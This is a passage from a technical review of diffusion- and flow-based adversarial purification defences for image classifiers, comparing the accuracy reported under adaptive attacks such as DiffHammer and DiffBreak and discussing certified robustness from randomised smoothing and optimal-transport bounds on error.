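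FlowPure's attack-trained purifiers lost almost all their accuracy when Collaert and colleagues tested them with DiffHammer. Wang, Fu and colleagues introduced this adaptive attack on diffusion purifiers in a 2024 paper of the same name. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. GDMP is the guided diffusion purifier mentioned earlier. In the last column, an image counts as a failure if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label.

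| Purifier | Unaware PGD, average | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, all ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 92.23% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, trained on CW | 87.33% | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 88.81% | 43.12% | 21.87% |
| DiffPure | 89.10% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
| GDMP | 91.48% | 33.78% | 14.90% |
| ADBM | 89.08% | 32.35% | 13.15% |

The two purifiers that collapsed are the only ones in the table that use no randomness. Collaert and colleagues suggest that a fixed mapping is easier to exploit with gradients. The result for ADBM supports this, because ADBM was also trained on perturbations but adds noise, and it kept about a third of its accuracy. Training on attacks therefore doesn't by itself explain the collapse, although there is little reason to expect a purifier fitted closely to one distribution to work on another.

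The Gaussian version's failures are concentrated in certain images. It was right in all ten runs on 21.87% of images. If it had a 43% chance of being right on every image, that would happen for only about one image in 4,500. So it must have been fairly reliable on some images and right in only about a quarter of runs on the rest.

As in Nie and colleagues' tests, more noise helped only up to a point. When Collaert and colleagues raised DiffPure's noising steps from 50 to 100, its average accuracy under DiffHammer rose from 17.83% to 39.74%, but it levelled off at just under 42% after 130 steps.

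### Why DiffPure's figures kept falling

An adaptive attack on DiffPure requires the gradient of the loss through the whole purifier. The original version takes about 100 denoising steps, and storing the intermediate results of all of them requires an impractical amount of memory, so early evaluations approximated the gradient. An attack that follows a poor approximation may fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, which makes the purifier look more robust than it is.

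Li and colleagues collected estimates of DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 8/255.

| Evaluation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, which substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues' original evaluation | 71.29% |
| An evaluation with exact gradients but a less thorough search | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim's method | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 45.83% |

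In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed exact gradients through a shorter denoising process that removes the same total amount of noise, then used them to attack the full process. In their tests, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%, and GDMP's from 75.59% under the BPDA attack to 24.06%. Attacking DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, with direct gradients lowered its accuracy from 47.18% to zero.

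Li and colleagues computed the exact gradient through all 100 denoising steps by recalculating intermediate results as needed. With 200 PGD steps and 20 purifications per step, attacking one image took 400,000 evaluations of the diffusion network. Doubling the number of purifications gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of PGD steps gave 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind no longer helped the attack.

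The last drop in the table is less certain than the earlier ones. Li and colleagues list 51.13% for Lee and Kim's method, but Lee and Kim's own figure of 46.84% is one percentage point above the new estimate, which is within the variation between repeated tests. Most of the decline came from replacing the original gradient method.

### Repeated attempts

Evaluating a randomised purifier takes more than better gradients. Wang and colleagues argue that testing it once per image understates the risk from repeated submissions, and that averaging gradients over many purifications can misdirect an attack. Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to exploit.

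Repeated attempts lower accuracy even without a perturbation. In Collaert and colleagues' tests, DiffPure classified 89.99% of clean images correctly on average, but only 73.69% correctly in all ten runs. The 17.70% under DiffHammer should therefore be compared with 73.69%, which still leaves a drop of about 56 percentage points.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier programs for computing gradients through diffusion purifiers, including the one published with DiffHammer. Some errors came from small mismatches in the timing of the denoising steps. Another affected guided purifiers such as GDMP, which also use the input to guide denoising. Earlier programs left this use of the input out of their calculations, so they missed part of the gradient.

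With corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.19%, counting an image as a failure if any of its ten purifications failed. It had been 36.91% under the same kind of attack in DiffHammer's evaluation. GDMP's accuracy fell from 31.05% to 7.03%. These scores are very strict because Kassis and colleagues checked ten purifications after every step of the attack, for up to 100 steps. Some attacks may have succeeded as much because of the number of attempts as because of the perturbation.

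The other measure takes the most common label after purifying each image ten times. This makes it less sensitive to a single unlucky run, because the attacker has to mislead the classifier on most of the copies. DiffPure scored 39.45% and GDMP 16.8%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and eight copies of each image, the two purifiers scored about 30% to 33%, depending on the classifier.

The errors in DiffHammer's program also cast doubt on FlowPure's 43.12% accuracy. Collaert and colleagues used DiffHammer's implementations for their baselines and attacked FlowPure using a five-step approximation of its ten-step process. A better attack could lower FlowPure's accuracy further.

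A faulty gradient can make a defense look much stronger than it is, as happened with MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier. It generates an image from pure noise, using the attacked image only as guidance. Its reported accuracy under attack was above 92% because earlier programs ignored the gradient through the guidance. Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% and 4.3% with two classifiers when a single failure was enough to count against the defense. With a majority vote over 128 copies, accuracy was still only 25.78% and 27.73%.

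Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem that adaptive attacks "optimize the entire reverse diffusion process" and so defeat the theory behind these purifiers. The theorem describes the attack as changing the diffusion network's parameters, although the attacker changes only the input. It does establish that the gradient passes through the purifier, which lets an attacker look for inputs that the purifier handles badly. That undermines the assumption that the purifier's output will always look like a clean image, but the experiments are better evidence of how often such inputs exist within a given perturbation budget, which the theorem doesn't show.

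Their most damaging attack uses smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. It replaces the ℓ∞ budget with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Even with a majority vote over 128 copies on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was at most 3.13% and GDMP's at most 0.39%. These results are consistent with the earlier calculation that a denoiser removes fine patterns but leaves coarse ones mostly in place. The scores are not comparable with those at 8/255, because a smooth perturbation can change individual pixel values by more than that.

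### Conflicting results for ADBM

Li and colleagues found that ADBM was more accurate than DiffPure under adaptive ℓ∞ attack, with 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure. Collaert and colleagues found the reverse, with 32.35% for ADBM and 40.64% for DiffPure. On CIFAR-100, they measured 7.13% for ADBM and 15.87% for DiffPure. Variation between repeated tests is too small to explain these gaps.

The choice of classifier alone does not explain the conflict. In their main test, Li and colleagues used a larger classifier than Collaert and colleagues did, but they repeated the test with a network of the same design and size as the one in the FlowPure tests. ADBM still scored higher, 45.3% to 42.4%.

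DiffHammer itself is also an unlikely explanation. When Collaert and colleagues used the weaker BPDA attack, ADBM again trailed DiffPure, by 65.25% to 71.74%.

A more promising explanation is that their attacker had better gradients for ADBM than for DiffPure. ADBM took five denoising steps, and the attacker computed gradients through all five. DiffPure took ten, but the attacker approximated its gradients using five. In Li and colleagues' comparison, both purifiers took five steps and the attacker had exact gradients for both.

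The purifiers also differed in how much randomness they used. In the FlowPure tests, DiffPure added fresh noise at every denoising step, while ADBM added noise only at the start. In Li and colleagues' comparison, neither added fresh noise during denoising. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, fresh noise raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the attacker didn't know the random numbers. That could account for much of the eight-point gap on CIFAR-10.

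Finally, Collaert and colleagues trained their own copy of ADBM with the original code and settings. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.93%, almost the same as the 91.9% that Li and colleagues measured. The copy could still be less robust than the original, because accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to robustness against adaptive attacks.

Li and colleagues ran the two purifiers in the same way, so their test isolates the effect of ADBM's training better than the FlowPure test does. Their result is reasonable evidence that the training helps. The FlowPure test suggests that the benefit is small enough for other design choices, or a less favourable evaluation, to outweigh it.

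### Are unaware attackers the realistic case?

Collaert and colleagues accept that no purifier they tested is practical against an attacker with full access to it. They argue for studying attackers who are unaware of the purifier, because real attackers mostly work from openly available classifiers. This is plausible, but they don't count real attacks, and they cite one study of practical threats for the claim that attackers usually interact little with their targets. The growth of public models could also help attackers who know the purifier, since purifiers can be public too, and FlowPure's own code is available online.

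An attacker who doesn't know the recovery method can still defeat the attack-trained purifiers by choosing an attack they weren't trained on, as the earlier CIFAR-10 results showed. The failures were worse on CIFAR-100, where the PGD-trained FlowPure was 18.05% accurate under ℓ∞ Square and 4.47% accurate under ℓ2 APGD. The CW-trained purifier was 18.57% accurate under ℓ2 APGD.

DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied much less, staying between 88.8% and 89.8% across all eight attacks that Collaert and colleagues tried from the AutoAttack suite. Focusing on attackers who don't know the recovery method is therefore easier to justify for purifiers that rely on Gaussian noise than for those that learn a particular perturbation distribution.

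Some attackers fall between the unaware and the adaptive. They can send images to the whole system and see its answers, but not its gradients. Li and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, including Square with 5,000 search steps. The table also includes the strongest of their four classifiers trained on attacked images.

| Attack using only the system's answers | No defence | Adversarial training | DiffPure | ADBM |
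|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 6.64% | 81.89% | 90.92% | 91.31% |
| Square | 2.44% | 76.30% | 90.53% | 91.50% |
| SPSA | 1.37% | 82.13% | 90.33% | 90.72% |

These results support Collaert and colleagues' view that the worst case can make a purifier look less useful than it is. But a purifier's randomness makes its outputs noisy, which can disrupt a search that treats each output as reliable. An attacker who repeats each query and averages the outputs could do better.

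How many times an attacker can try also depends on the application. A login system may block someone after ten failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter often has no such limit.

### Retraining the classifier instead

Adversarial training does not recover the original images, but Collaert and colleagues concede that it works better than purification against attackers with full gradient access.

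In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained classifier, from 2023, was 70.72% accurate under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 93.25% accurate on clean images. ADBM was worse on both, at 47.7% and 91.9%. Li and colleagues tested the trained classifiers with AutoAttack and the purifiers with their own version of PGD, because they judged each to be the stronger attack for that type of defence.

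Adversarial training did better than ADBM under ℓ∞ attack, but ADBM did better under norms absent from training. Under ℓ1 attack, ADBM was 49.6% accurate and the same adversarially trained classifier was 8.48% accurate. Under ℓ2 attack, the figures were 63.3% and 28.98%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training was again more accurate under ℓ∞ attack (50.3% to 25.2%), and ADBM was more accurate under ℓ2 attack (61.3% to 25.0%).

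Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't solve the problem. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked the system with their smooth perturbations, its accuracy was 0.78%.

### Guarantees from added noise

A defender can avoid this contest between attacks and defences by proving that no perturbation below a certain size will change the predicted label. The proof doesn't rely on a model of p(δ | x), so it also holds against adaptive attackers.

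Denoised Smoothing, which Gong and colleagues used as a baseline, aims for such a guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs each copy through a denoiser and an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label. Suppose a label comes up with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

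can change the answer. Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To see why, imagine the set of all noisy images that the system would give this label. The noise falls inside the set with probability p. A perturbation moves the centre of the noise, and it does the most damage if the set ends at a flat boundary directly in its path. To contain a share p of the noise, this boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original centre. After a perturbation of length d in that direction, the probability of the label is

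Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Any other set with the same starting probability would lose less.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. That is more than the average CW perturbation of 0.42 on CIFAR-10, but just over a third of the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

Reaching 1.74 with the same noise would require p to be at least 0.99975, or no more than one wrong answer in about 4,000 noisy copies. The defender also has to estimate p by running the system. Even if every answer were correct, establishing such a high probability with 99.9% confidence would take about 27,000 runs. At the speed Collaert and colleagues measured for DiffPure, those runs would take more than nine minutes per image.

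Increasing σ to 1 would lower the required probability to about 0.96. But the noise's standard deviation would then equal the full range from black to white, leaving the denoiser very little of the picture to work with.

The same formula applies to DiffPure if the defender takes a vote over many runs. Its usual 100 noising steps are equivalent to adding noise with σ ≈ 0.17, so a label with p = 0.9 has a radius of only 0.22. No feasible number of runs could establish a radius of 1.74. DiffPure may still resist some larger perturbations, but the formula can't guarantee it.

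Gong and colleagues' result of 27.27% for Denoised Smoothing doesn't contradict the guarantee. They used the denoiser's output directly, without the noisy copies and the vote, and their attack had a much larger budget. The guarantee applies only to the label, so the denoised copies may all look different from the original image and still produce the same label.

Kassis and colleagues consider these guarantees too limited for practical use because they require thousands of runs per image and cover only small ℓ2 perturbations. An attacker may be able to make a larger change that people still don't notice, as with the smooth perturbations.

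### When no recovery method can work

Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport to derive a lower bound on the error of any defence. The bound applies to purifiers because a purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier.

Suppose two classes are equally common. Match each image in one class with an image in the other, and call a match a collision if the two are adversarially indistinguishable, so that any system must get at least one of them wrong. A random answer doesn't help, because the probabilities of the two labels can't add up to more than one. If a share m of the images can be matched in collisions, the attacker can force an average error of at least

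m / 2.

Optimal transport matches two distributions so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Here the penalty for a pair of images is zero if they collide and one if they don't, so the lowest-penalty matching has the most collisions and gives the strongest bound. In the 100-coordinate example, the error is 50% because a shift of 0.3 is enough to match every image with one it collides with.

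On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, an attacker can turn two images into the same image only if none of their 3,072 values differ by more than 16 brightness levels. Photographs of different kinds of object are rarely that similar, and people can usually still recognise an image after an attack of this size. The unavoidable error is therefore probably small, and the poor results of current purifiers don't show that label recovery is impossible.

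Recovering the exact pixels is harder, because an attacker can also turn two images of the same class into the same image. For example, if one copy of a photograph is 16 levels brighter than another, an attacker could brighten the darker copy by eight levels and darken the brighter one by eight, which would make them identical. A purifier could still restore the correct label, but it couldn't tell which copy the attacker started from.
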